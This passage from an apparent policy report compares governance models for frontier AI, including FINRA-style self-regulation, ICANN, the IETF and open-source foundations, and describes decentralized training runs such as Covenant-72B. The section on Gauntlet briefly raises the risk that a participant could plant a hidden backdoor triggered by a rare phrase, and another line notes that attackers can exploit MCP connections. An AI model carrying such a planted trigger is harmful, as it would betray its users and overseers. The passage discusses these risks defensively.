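The Authority would add auditors and more specific standards to what the Forum does. It would still lack compulsory membership, a right to inspect, penalties and a public agency that could step in. Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above the danger threshold on a test of biological knowledge. An AI body with FINRA's powers could order more tests, suspend the model if the laboratory released it anyway, and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the body failed to act, the supervising agency could go to court. Under the reported plan, the laboratory could ignore the result or leave the Authority.

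Members could fix part of this by contract, promising to admit auditors and to deposit money they would forfeit for a violation. Regulators may also act against a company that falsely tells customers it follows a standard. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and those least willing to accept a costly rule are the least likely to sign.

### Expertise, speed and equal rules for rivals

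Thomas argues that the people who best understand a frontier model work for the company that built it. Much of what an inspector needs to know about training data and safety tests is secret, and some has never been written down. An industry-funded body could pay market salaries, which a government agency cannot, and laboratories could lend it safety staff to help write audit rules. These staff would know where to look for problems, but they would return to an employer whose stock they might own. It would therefore be safer to have them explain the technology than decide whether a rival may release a model.

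FINRA's two tracks for making rules would help an AI body keep up with the technology. The body could replace an outdated test immediately, while the supervising agency kept the power to reverse the change. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports the idea on the grounds that conventional rulemaking is too slow for frontier AI. The same outlet had earlier published a case for abolishing FINRA as opaque and unaccountable. The fast track would work well for routine updates, but a new kind of danger might need a major rule. That would take a few months on the slower track, and the lead in frontier AI can change hands within weeks.

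The best argument for a compulsory body is that it binds competitors equally. Thomas points out that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it did not want to commit alone while rivals raced ahead, and that OpenAI cut its testing time before release. As with Amodei's waiting period, no member falls behind the others if all of them have to wait. A voluntary body loses this advantage as soon as one serious competitor stays out.

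A compulsory American body would have gaps too. It could require foreign companies to pass its tests before selling models in the United States, but Kahn notes that this would not stop a government from building a model for its own military. It also would not stop an American from downloading weights that a Chinese laboratory had posted online.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, objects to the leading American laboratories writing the rules. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused them of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Thomas replies that compliance would do little to keep newcomers out, since a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. That is true of testing fees, but the rules could favor the founders in other ways. For example, the founders could require safeguards that only a hosted model can have, which would exclude anyone who publishes weights. Hassabis expects the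 "Frontier Lab" label to carry prestige, so a company the founders left out might lose customers even without a ban.

The advocacy group ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) wants developers to advise on safety standards but not set them, and says the government should have final authority. Thomas would give each member company a board seat and add independent directors. Independents would need at least thirteen seats to outnumber twelve member companies but only four to outnumber three founders, so an independent majority would be easier to set up at the start than to negotiate later.

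Thomas concedes that a body with a dozen powerful members would concentrate influence more than FINRA does, but thinks a supervisor could watch a dozen companies more closely than 3,000. Hansmann's point about lenient co-owners is a reason to let the independent directors decide penalties. Critics accuse FINRA of going easy on large firms (see the comparison of capture below).

An AI inspector would also hold far more sensitive information than a financial one. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would become a major target for spies. Some of its findings, such as a model's ability to attack a particular system, might need to be kept secret. The article recommends separating three jobs. People paid only with non-industry money would define what counts as safe, industry would pay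 for shared testing tools, and a separate operation would evaluate the models. This would weaken the link between funding the tests and passing them, but it would also be somewhat slower than having one organization write, run and revise each test.

### Dean Ball's private overseers

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, has proposed a version with several private overseers instead of one. The government would license them, and each developer could join the one it preferred or join none. A developer that joined and followed its overseer's rules would receive protection from some lawsuits. If an overseer let a member ignore the rules, the government could revoke the overseer's license, and all of its members would lose their protection.

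The risk that all members could lose their protection is meant to make them police one another. Competition among overseers could also reveal better ways to test models, and a developer would not be limited to a single body run by its rivals.

But developers could also look for the easiest overseer. Let *V* be the value of the legal protection to a developer, *q* the yearly chance that its overseer loses its license, and *c* the yearly cost of following the overseer's rules. A developer that cares only about money will choose the strict overseer if

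(*q*(lenient) − *q*(strict)) × *V* > *c*(strict) − *c*(lenient)

Suppose the protection is worth $1 billion, and the yearly chance of losing it is 5% with a lenient overseer and 1% with a strict one. The strict overseer is then worth an extra $40 million a year. If its rules cost $100 million more a year to follow, the developer will choose the lenient one. If the government never revokes a license, strictness brings no financial benefit. The plan therefore needs a public agency that can tell good overseers from bad ones and is willing to punish several companies at once.

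The incentive is weakest for the worst disasters, because protection from a trillion-dollar claim is worth no more to a company than protection from a claim just large enough to bankrupt it. Meanwhile, the victims of a smaller accident might lose their right to compensation.

Thomas also doubts that members will police one another if an overseer covers a narrow use of AI and has few members. Requiring each overseer to have a minimum number of members would help, but the result would look much like a self-regulatory organization without public rulemaking. A California bill, SB-813, had a similar structure when Thomas wrote in April. A state commission would license private verifiers, and companies that passed verification would gain legal benefits, but no company would have to take part.

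### Agreements among competitors

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, without examining their effects in detail. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) includes safety projects and standard-setting among the forms of cooperation that can help competition.

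A shared test of what models know about biological weapons would probably be lawful. An agreement among companies not to release better models before March would be riskier, because it would limit what customers can buy. Courts might not accept a good motive as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was unreasonable.

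Two statutes reduce the antitrust risk of some kinds of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge research ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, anyone who wins an antitrust suit against them over the venture recovers only actual losses, instead of three times that amount. Congress extended similar treatment to standards bodies in 2004, but only to those that are open and balanced, work by consensus and allow appeals. This protection covers the organization but not the companies that take part. A body that three companies design in private would have to open up considerably to qualify, and even then the law would not authorize a joint slowdown.

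On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought that safety work need not wait for one. Similar public statements are not enough to prove an agreement, and the law generally lets competitors lobby together for regulation. A private body that set release dates would be easier to challenge under antitrust law.

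In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on whether AI companies should have a formal exemption. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which discussions the government considers safe, but they could still face private lawsuits like the subscribers'. FINRA is less exposed to such suits because Congress created the system in which brokers coordinate and the SEC supervises them. A similar law for AI would do more than a waiver for private talks, because outsiders could comment on the rules and a public agency could reject those that served only to keep out competitors.

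### Public power in private hands

Such a law would raise a constitutional problem that a voluntary body avoids. Under the "private nondelegation" doctrine, Congress may give government power to a private group only if that power stays under public control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law because a public commission had the final say.

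Thomas would also give a federal agency final authority over an AI body's rules and penalties. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, agrees that the case for using private experts is serious, since the government lacks expertise and moves slowly. But the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) warns that supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers and the ways audited self-regulation has failed before.

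The details of a private regulator's legal powers and supervision can affect whether courts uphold it. Congress created the horse-racing regulator, a private body, in 2020 under the Federal Trade Commission's supervision. A federal appeals court ruled against the law in 2022, largely because the commission could reject the body's rules but not rewrite them. Congress gave the commission the power to rewrite them within weeks, but appeals courts then disagreed about whether the private body could enforce the rules.

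In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body might face the same restriction when it needed to act within hours, for example to suspend a model that was helping people carry out cyberattacks. Congress could prepare for this by letting the body recommend an emergency suspension and having an official at the supervising agency order it.

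Giving the agency more control makes the arrangement easier to defend in court, but also gives the president more influence over it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. An official whom the president can fire at will might approve a model from a favored company or delay one from a critic.

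Gadinis prefers the system that produces international accounting standards. The accounting profession set up the original committee in 1973 and ran it for a quarter of a century. A 2001 reform separated the board that writes the standards from the industry that funds it. Board members became full-time and gave up their ties to accounting firms. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. A similar AI board would write requirements for laboratories, and independent auditors would check whether the laboratories met them.

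This would limit both the companies' control and the president's, but it would not make the standards compulsory. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to follow the accounting standards, and a legislature or regulator would have to do the same for AI. Auditors can check whether a laboratory ran the tests it promised, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, so a laboratory could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

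## Open standards bodies and open-source foundations

Unlike accounting standards, internet standards spread without a legal requirement, because a product that ignores them can't communicate with other products. Open-source foundations also rely on voluntary cooperation, since nobody has to use Linux or contribute to it. Both have let competitors share technology for decades.

### How the IETF makes a standard

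The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes many of the protocols that computers use to route data, encrypt web traffic and deliver email. It has no members. Anyone can join a working group by subscribing to its mailing list, and participants speak for themselves even if an employer pays them to be there. More than 7,000 people take part each year, according to the IETF.

Salz and Bradner (2026), in *The Internet Standards Process*, set out the procedure in a draft revision of rules that date from 1996. A typical standard goes through six steps:

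1. An author posts a proposal, called an Internet-Draft. Anyone may write one, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it.
2. A working group adopts the draft. The group's chairs appoint editors, and participants argue over the text on the public mailing list. They must confirm on the list anything they agree at a meeting.
3. The chairs decide whether the group has reached "rough consensus".
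4. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, a committee of senior volunteers, invites comments from anyone for at least two weeks, or four if no working group backed the draft. It then approves the draft or sends it back.
5. An editor publishes the approved text as a "Request for Comments", with the status of Proposed Standard.
6. After at least six months, the steering group can promote it to Internet Standard if two or more independent implementations work together and are in wide use.

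Many common protocols never take the last step, because companies can already use a Proposed Standard.

The IETF's guide to working groups defines rough consensus to mean that "a very large majority of those who care must agree". The group must also have addressed the minority's objections, though it need not accept them. Chairs may take a poll but do not count it as a vote. Because the IETF has no membership list, a company could win a real vote by subscribing 500 employees to the mailing list. Under rough consensus, one engineer who shows that a protocol leaks passwords should be able to delay it, however many people support it.

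This gives the chairs a lot of discretion. A participant who thinks the chairs misjudged the consensus can appeal to the responsible area director, then to the steering group and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. A committee of ten volunteers, selected by lottery from regular participants, chooses the members of both bodies. No more than two of the ten may have the same employer.

The IETF does not check whether anyone follows its standards. It doesn't need to, because a browser that ignores them can't open encrypted pages. But an AI model works just as well if its developer skips a safety test. Chris McElroy, writing on CircleID, a website about internet policy, asks whether AI needs an "IETF for Weights" if laboratories don't need compatible models to function.

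The IETF's work on AI has been slow where participants want different things. In January 2025 it set up a group to let website owners state how AI companies may use their content. The group thought it was nearly finished, but its final call for comments that September brought fundamental objections, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). Participants pointed out that search engines use AI throughout, so a publisher who refused all AI might disappear from search results. The editors then proposed separate preferences for model training, AI output and search.

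In August 2026, the revised draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carried a notice that its contents did not reflect consensus. Even a finished standard would only let publishers state preferences about the use of their content, which an AI company could ignore unless a law or contract required it to comply.

### ICANN and the Mok–Bekele dispute

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit founded in 1998, has more power because it controls something that must be unique. It coordinates the internet's root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .africa. Two organizations can't both run .africa, because the same address might then lead to different websites.

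ICANN uses a chain of contracts to bind people who never deal with it directly. It signs agreements with the registries that run generic domains and accredits the registrars that sell names to the public. Registrars must include rules in their customers' contracts, among them a duty to accept arbitration of trademark complaints. Customers who lose in arbitration can lose their domain name, and ICANN can withdraw accreditation from registrars that break the rules. Visa bound merchants through their banks in much the same way. Registries for country domains, such as .de, mostly set their own policies.

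ICANN's board has sixteen voting directors. A nominating committee chooses eight. The bodies for generic domains, country domains and internet addresses choose two each, an organization of individual users chooses one, and the chief executive holds the last seat. Governments advise the board but do not vote. In 2016 the US government gave up its supervisory contract, and the participating groups gained the power to remove directors and reject budgets if enough of them agree. People who believe the board broke ICANN's bylaws can ask for an independent review.

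In March 2026 Charles Mok, a Stanford scholar who has held several posts at ICANN, and Sophia Bekele, whose company had applied to run .africa, argued about what this record means for AI. Mok's CircleID article *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* attributes ICANN's success to unusual circumstances: the US government wanted to hand over control, the internet's pioneers had already built the institutions, the resource had to be unique, and fees on domain names provided a steady income. AI has none of these advantages, and most governments want a choice of AI systems rather than a single one. Mok would borrow only the principle that companies, engineers and civil society should share decisions with governments.

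Bekele replied in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that outsiders' place in ICANN is weaker than it looks. She cites more than a dozen independent reviews, among them:

- Her own company proved that the board had violated its bylaws, but did not get .africa. A court then refused to hear the rest of the case because the company had told the review panel that it could not sue.
- An applicant for .inc, .llc and .llp won its review and $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still denied the applications.
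- A dispute over .persiangulf lasted eleven years and ended in January 2026, when the panel learned that the claimant had ceased to exist in 2018.

Bekele thought Mok was proposing ICANN as a template for AI governance. Mok replied that he had argued the opposite, and Bekele then quoted a 2024 post in which Mok had called ICANN a "potential model". By May, Mok (2026) was asking in *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?* whether governments could write regulations with multistakeholder participation. Both agree that ICANN should not govern AI and that its mandate is too narrow to do so, but they disagree about how much power its procedures give to people outside the industry.

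Bekele was a party to the .africa case, and no court has tested her allegations of staff misconduct. Her cases come from applicants with grievances, so they do not show how often ICANN decides badly, but they do show that a claimant can prove a violation and gain almost nothing from it. An AI body's charter should therefore state what a successful claimant receives, such as a new decision by different people within a fixed number of days.

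AI has no equivalent of the internet's root zone, and the closest substitute is advanced computing. In the Visa-style design, the cloud companies' checks would give a safety body power over laboratories similar to ICANN's power over registrars. But a laboratory could try another provider or build its own data center, whereas nobody can use a second root zone without splitting the internet.

### Maintainers, sponsors and the right to fork

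Open-source foundations have to raise money from companies without letting them buy control of the code. To prevent this, the Apache Software Foundation, founded in 1999, admits only individuals as members, who elect its nine directors. Sponsors pay for servers, lawyers and staff but get no board seat. Each project has a management committee, and contributors who earn its trust become "committers", who may change the code directly. Anyone with voting rights on the project can veto a change but must give a technical reason. A new release needs at least three votes in favor and more votes for than against.

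The Linux Foundation is a trade association, and companies can pay for seats on its board. Its larger projects often have a governing board, where paying members control the budget, and a separate technical committee that looks after the code. Linux is run by maintainers who each handle one part of the system and pass changes up to Linus Torvalds, who started it in 1991 and has the final say. The foundation pays Torvalds but does not tell him which changes to accept. Companies can still gain influence by employing maintainers (see the comparison of capture below).

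The right to fork limits what these leaders can do. In 2014 leading contributors to Node.js, a program for running web servers, fell out with Joyent, the company that controlled it, and released their own version, io.js. Within a year the two versions had merged under a new foundation, where an independent committee made the technical decisions.

A fork can also happen quickly. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, stopped releasing new versions under an open-source license. Engineers from Amazon, Google and other companies copied the last open version, and about a week later the Linux Foundation announced it under the name Valkey. Redis returned to an open-source license in May 2025.

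Forking is rare because the code is the only part of a project that is easy to copy. The new group needs another name, since the old owner usually keeps the trademark, and it has to persuade programmers to maintain the copy for years. Leaders can therefore safely annoy a few contributors, but not most of them. Users who can't program have much less influence. Open code also hasn't necessarily been checked by anyone, as the Heartbleed bug and the xz backdoor showed (see the comparison of safety discipline below).

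### The Agentic AI Foundation

AI companies already use this model for the software that surrounds their models. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation for tools used by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), it began with three projects:

- Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to data and other software. Developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, each of which offers a model some tool or source of data.
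- OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for the instructions that a software project gives to coding agents.
- The payments company Block contributed goose, a program for building and running agents.

These companies had a clear reason to share a protocol. Without one, linking ten AI applications to a hundred tools could require 1,000 separate connections (10 × 100). With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs only one adapter, for a total of 110. Each company that adopts the protocol also makes it more useful to the others.

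The Agentic AI Foundation's founding "platinum" members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Platinum membership cost $350,000 and guaranteed a seat on the governing board, according to the foundation. At that price the eight paid $2.8 million in total, a small sum for companies that train frontier models.

The board controls the budget and admits new projects. Each platinum member also has one seat on the technical committee that reviews those projects (Nalley 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). Lower-tier members can join working groups on subjects such as security, and the "gold" members gained a board representative in January 2026. David Nalley, who became chair in February, works for Amazon Web Services. The founders therefore have most of the power over which projects the foundation accepts.

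They have less formal power over the projects themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives its positions to individuals rather than companies to "prevent capture by any single organization", according to its governance proposal. Its core maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on changes. But the lead maintainers appoint and remove the core maintainers, and David Soria Parra, who was the only lead maintainer until April 2026, works for Anthropic. That month the project added a second lead maintainer, Den Delimarsky, and brought an Amazon engineer into the core group, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. If Anthropic tried to change the protocol to favor itself, rivals could copy the specification and continue developing it without Anthropic.

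The foundation grew quickly in 2026. Membership rose from 146 organizations in February to 305 in October, when the new members included the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). By then it had ten projects, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba for running agents' code in isolation. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly developed an MCP extension, released in January, that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation, and a major revision of MCP followed in July.

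The IETF also wants a role in this work. At a July 2026 meeting in Vienna, participants favored forming a group on agent communication by 154 to 51 in a nonbinding poll, but rejected the group's proposed scope by 124 to 38. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records that one participant asked why the developers of MCP and a similar protocol, both already at the Linux Foundation, would rebuild their work on a new IETF layer. A standards body has little authority over a protocol that companies have already adopted from elsewhere.

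Shared protocols can make agents safer. MCP lets programs connect to servers they have never connected to before, and attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting access. Nalley describes proposals for verifying the programs, which would protect users of every model whose developer adopted them. The foundation could also agree on a format for logging what agents do. But it has no authority over how a laboratory trains a model or whether it releases one, and its members have not asked for that authority.

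### Why training is harder to share

A programmer can write an improvement to Linux at home, and a maintainer can add it without rebuilding everything else. Training a large model, by contrast, is one long computation on thousands of closely linked chips. Participants have to agree on the design and most of the data before it starts, and they can't easily combine the results of separate runs.

A common estimate of the arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is

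*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For the larger version of Apertus, a Swiss model released in 2025, *N* is 70 billion and *D* is 15 trillion, so *C* is about 6.3 × 10²⁴.

The developers who forked Redis needed only programmers and some servers. Anyone may copy Apertus free of charge, but a group that objected to its training data would have to repeat the training run, which takes roughly 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost $22 million.

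Adapting a model's existing weights costs much less than training a new model, so the right to fork protects dissenters who want a model for their own language or profession. It gives them little influence over the next generation of models, which someone has to pay to train. Forking also lets users remove the original safeguards.

### BLOOM, Apertus and OpenEuroLLM

Researchers have nevertheless built large models through open collaboration, mostly on public supercomputers.

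| | BLOOM | Apertus | OpenEuroLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Released July 2022 | Released September 2025 | February 2025 to early 2028 |
| Participants | More than 1,000 volunteer researchers | Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center | 20 European universities, companies and computing centers |
| Funding | French computing grant worth about €3 million | Mainly Swiss public funds | €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU |
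| Computing | 384 chips for about four months | Up to 4,096 chips | Time on European public supercomputers |
| Output | A model with 176 billion parameters | Models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters | Planned family of models for all official EU languages |
| Training operations | 3.9 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ (larger model) | Depends on the final models |

BLOOM came from BigScience, a year-long research workshop that the AI company Hugging Face coordinated. Volunteers divided into working groups on data, model design, evaluation and ethics, and trained the model on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. It was slightly larger than OpenAI's GPT-3, which was then two years old, but generally did worse on tests in English. GPT-4, released eight months after BLOOM, took about fifty times as much computing to train.

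BigScience also tried to limit misuse through its license, which let anyone download BLOOM but prohibited certain uses, such as giving medical advice or generating disinformation. The volunteers had no practical way to find out who broke these terms, and they could not cut off a violator's access to a model that had already been downloaded.

Apertus had a more permanent institution behind it and a much larger computer. The technical report *Apertus* (2025) says Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer, has 10,752 advanced Nvidia chips. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, says the launch of Alps prompted Switzerland to build its own model. The developers wanted national control over the technology and a model that respected the rights of people whose data it used. They published the weights, training data and methods so that countries with fewer resources could reuse the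 parts they needed.

Apertus was among the best models that were equally open, but it was well behind the leading commercial models. Training it took about a third as much computing as GPT-4, which was two and a half years older, and less than a hundredth of MacAskill's proposed limit of 10²⁷ operations. Swiss control also had limits. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) credits engineers from two American suppliers, HPE and Nvidia, with essential help.

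OpenEuroLLM is closer to a consortium. Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and its members want to give European companies and public services open models that comply with EU law. Its early releases included small reference models of about 2 billion parameters, which help researchers compare training data in different languages. Its budget is less than 1% of the $6.6 billion that the bridge powers' blueprint projects for a leading training run in 2028. That budget doesn't include supercomputer time, which members have to apply for on machines they share with other scientists.

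Neither BLOOM nor Apertus, both built by open collaborations, has come close to the frontier. The strongest models with public weights come from companies such as Moonshot AI, which do not let outsiders govern the training. Open collaborations have done better with multilingual datasets, tests and training software, which other developers can reuse like ordinary code, without another supercomputer. To train models, they still depend on whoever allocates computing time. BLOOM and Apertus each needed months on a single public supercomputer, and the agency in charge of it could have stopped the project by giving the time to someone else.

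## Training by networks with no central owner

BLOOM and Apertus each depended on one public supercomputer. Decentralized training would spread the work over many owners' computers, so that no agency or cloud company could end a project by withdrawing its machines. Startups including Pluralis, Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models this way, but the field is small. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) estimate in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that its main startups had raised about $145 million in total, less than 1% of the $20.6 billion projected for a leading computer cluster in the bridge powers' blueprint.

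### Why training needs fast connections

A model learns in small steps. In each step, chips run the model on a batch of text, compare its predictions with the actual next words and compute a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight. Developers usually divide the text among several copies of the model, so each copy produces a different gradient. The chips have to average these gradients before the next step to keep the copies from diverging. Chips in a data center update one another several times per second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the news site Transformer.

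The gradient contains one number for every weight, which makes it about as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, on home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits per number, and with each participant sending and receiving once, a single exchange would take

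2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds

Over an ordinary internet connection, each training step of DeepSeek V3 would have taken more than eight days. The model needed about 235,000 steps, so training it would have taken over 5,000 years. Links inside a data center are roughly a thousand times faster.

Unreliable computers are another obstacle, because each step has to wait for the slowest chip. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta could bring in spare machines and restart from a saved copy. Volunteers' computers join and leave without warning, so a network that restarted every time would make little progress.

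### Local steps, compressed updates and split models

The main solution is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the group merges the results. Merging once every 500 steps cut communication by a factor of 500, with only a small loss in quality.

Participants can also send smaller updates by rounding each number to a few bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later.

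These methods require every participant to hold the whole model. Pluralis instead splits the model, so that each computer holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. It compresses these results about a hundredfold. This approach becomes easier as models grow, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data to pass along but quadruples the computing, which leaves more time to send the data.

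Merging separately trained copies is less efficient than keeping them synchronized. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If the same loss recurred with every eightfold increase in participants, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing power as a single data center. *SPICE* (2026), a method from November, reduces the decline in quality from merging by having each participant send smaller updates to more of the others.

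### Covenant-72B

The largest decentralized run for which full results are available is Covenant-72B, which the startup Covenant AI described in March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The formula used above for Apertus puts its training compute at 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than BLOOM's and about a thirteenth of Apertus's.

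Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, but nobody had to approve those who joined. At least 70 took part over the whole run. Up to 20 contributed to any one round of training, which worked as follows:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights and trains for 30 steps on text assigned to it. This takes 20 minutes.
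2. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones to find out how much each has changed.
3. A method called SparseLoCo compresses these changes, and the participant uploads them.
4. A program called Gauntlet selects the updates to use.
5. Everyone downloads the selected updates, averages them and applies the result, so that all copies are identical again.

SparseLoCo divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps the 64 largest in each block. It rounds each of those to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to record its position. What it leaves out goes into a running record, *e*. If Δ is the full set of changes in a round, then

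sent = *Q*(Top-64(0.95 *e* + Δ))

new *e* = 0.95 *e* + Δ − sent

*Q* is the rounding. If a weight changes slightly in the same direction every round, those changes add up in *e* until they are large enough to send.

An uncompressed block takes up 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits and a compressed one 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a 146-fold reduction. This shrinks the full update from 288 gigabytes to about 2. At 110 megabits per second, the upload limit that Lidin and colleagues give, sending it would take 143 seconds instead of nearly six hours.

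They report an even shorter average of 70 seconds per round for all communication. The chips would then have been computing for 1,200 of every 1,270 seconds, or 94.5% of the time. The figure for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, was about 82%.

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds. Besides the 143-second upload, each participant had to download up to 19 other updates, which would take about ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second. Lidin and colleagues do not explain the difference, but faster connections or transfers that overlapped with computing could account for it. Even if the transfers took that long and nothing overlapped, the chips would have been busy about 62% of the time, so the method would still be practical.

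### How Gauntlet pays strangers

Covenant-72B's training ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards contributors with its own token. Payment attracts people with expensive chips, but also people who want the reward without doing the work. Gauntlet has to detect the second group without repeating everyone's training.

A computer called a validator first runs quick checks on all participants, such as whether their copy of the model is up to date. It then applies some participants' updates to the model one at a time and measures whether each update improves the model's predictions on a small sample of text. Because a single small sample could be misleading, the validator also keeps a long-term ranking of participants, somewhat like a chess rating.

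To catch copying, the validator tests an update on the text assigned to that participant and on other text. Honest training should improve the model most on the assigned text. An update that improves it more on other text was probably copied from someone else's work, so the participant receives a negative score. Gauntlet also scales the updates it accepts to a typical size, so that no participant can dominate the average by submitting a very large change.

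On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and Gauntlet used the updates of 16.9 of them. The extra participants could quickly replace those who left.

These checks work well against laziness and crude sabotage. They would be weaker against someone trying to plant a hidden behavior, because an update could improve the model's predictions on ordinary text and also teach it to respond badly to a rare phrase. A company that trains its own model faces this risk mainly from its staff and data, while a permissionless network also faces it from anyone who can rent eight chips.

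### What it matched

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size that were trained in the ordinary way in data centers, Llama 2 from Meta and K2 from the research project LLM360. The last three rows show versions adapted for chat.

| | Covenant-72B (2026) | Llama 2 70B (2023) | K2 65B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
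| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 57.4% | 53.8% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 63.9% | 52.2% | 79.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.3% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 55.0% | 63.2% | 69.8% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 with a little over half as much computing. This suggests that merging updates over the internet did not ruin the model. It does not show that decentralized training is more efficient, because Covenant AI could use training text and methods that Meta did not have in 2023.

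Llama 2 was almost three years old by then. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but it might seem "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

### Later runs in 2026

Several later projects claimed records or advances, but those that published enough figures to compare used much less computing than Covenant-72B.

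Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100-billion-parameter model that the company Macrocosmos split among 48 older Nvidia chips in five American data centers. It trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. That comes to 6.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/700 of Covenant-72B's total. The run tested the system and did not produce a finished model.

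Other claims also emphasize size. The company 0G advertises a training framework for 107 billion parameters, and Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four internet-connected machines. A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its quality unless it also trained on enough text. Nous Research's Consilience, with 40 billion parameters, scored 24.2% on MMLU in Lidin and colleagues' tests, close to the 25% expected from guessing on its four-choice questions.

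Pluralis-8B, from July 2026, had only 8.6 billion parameters but did more to open up participation. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most of them using consumer graphics cards, helped train it on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a data center with Nvidia's H100 chips would have.

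Cruz objected that few people could afford to join Covenant-72B's network, although it was formally open to everyone, because the eight B200 chips required cost about $50 an hour, or $36,000 for a month. A single chip for Orion-100B cost as little as $1.25 an hour.

Teutonic, which took over Covenant-72B's part of the Bittensor network, had contributors compete instead of merging their work. Contributors took the current best model, trained it further on their own computers and submitted the result as a challenger. An automatic test ran both models on the same text, and the challenger won only if its predictions were better by a set margin. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports 2,163 such contests between June and August 2026, of which challengers won 203.

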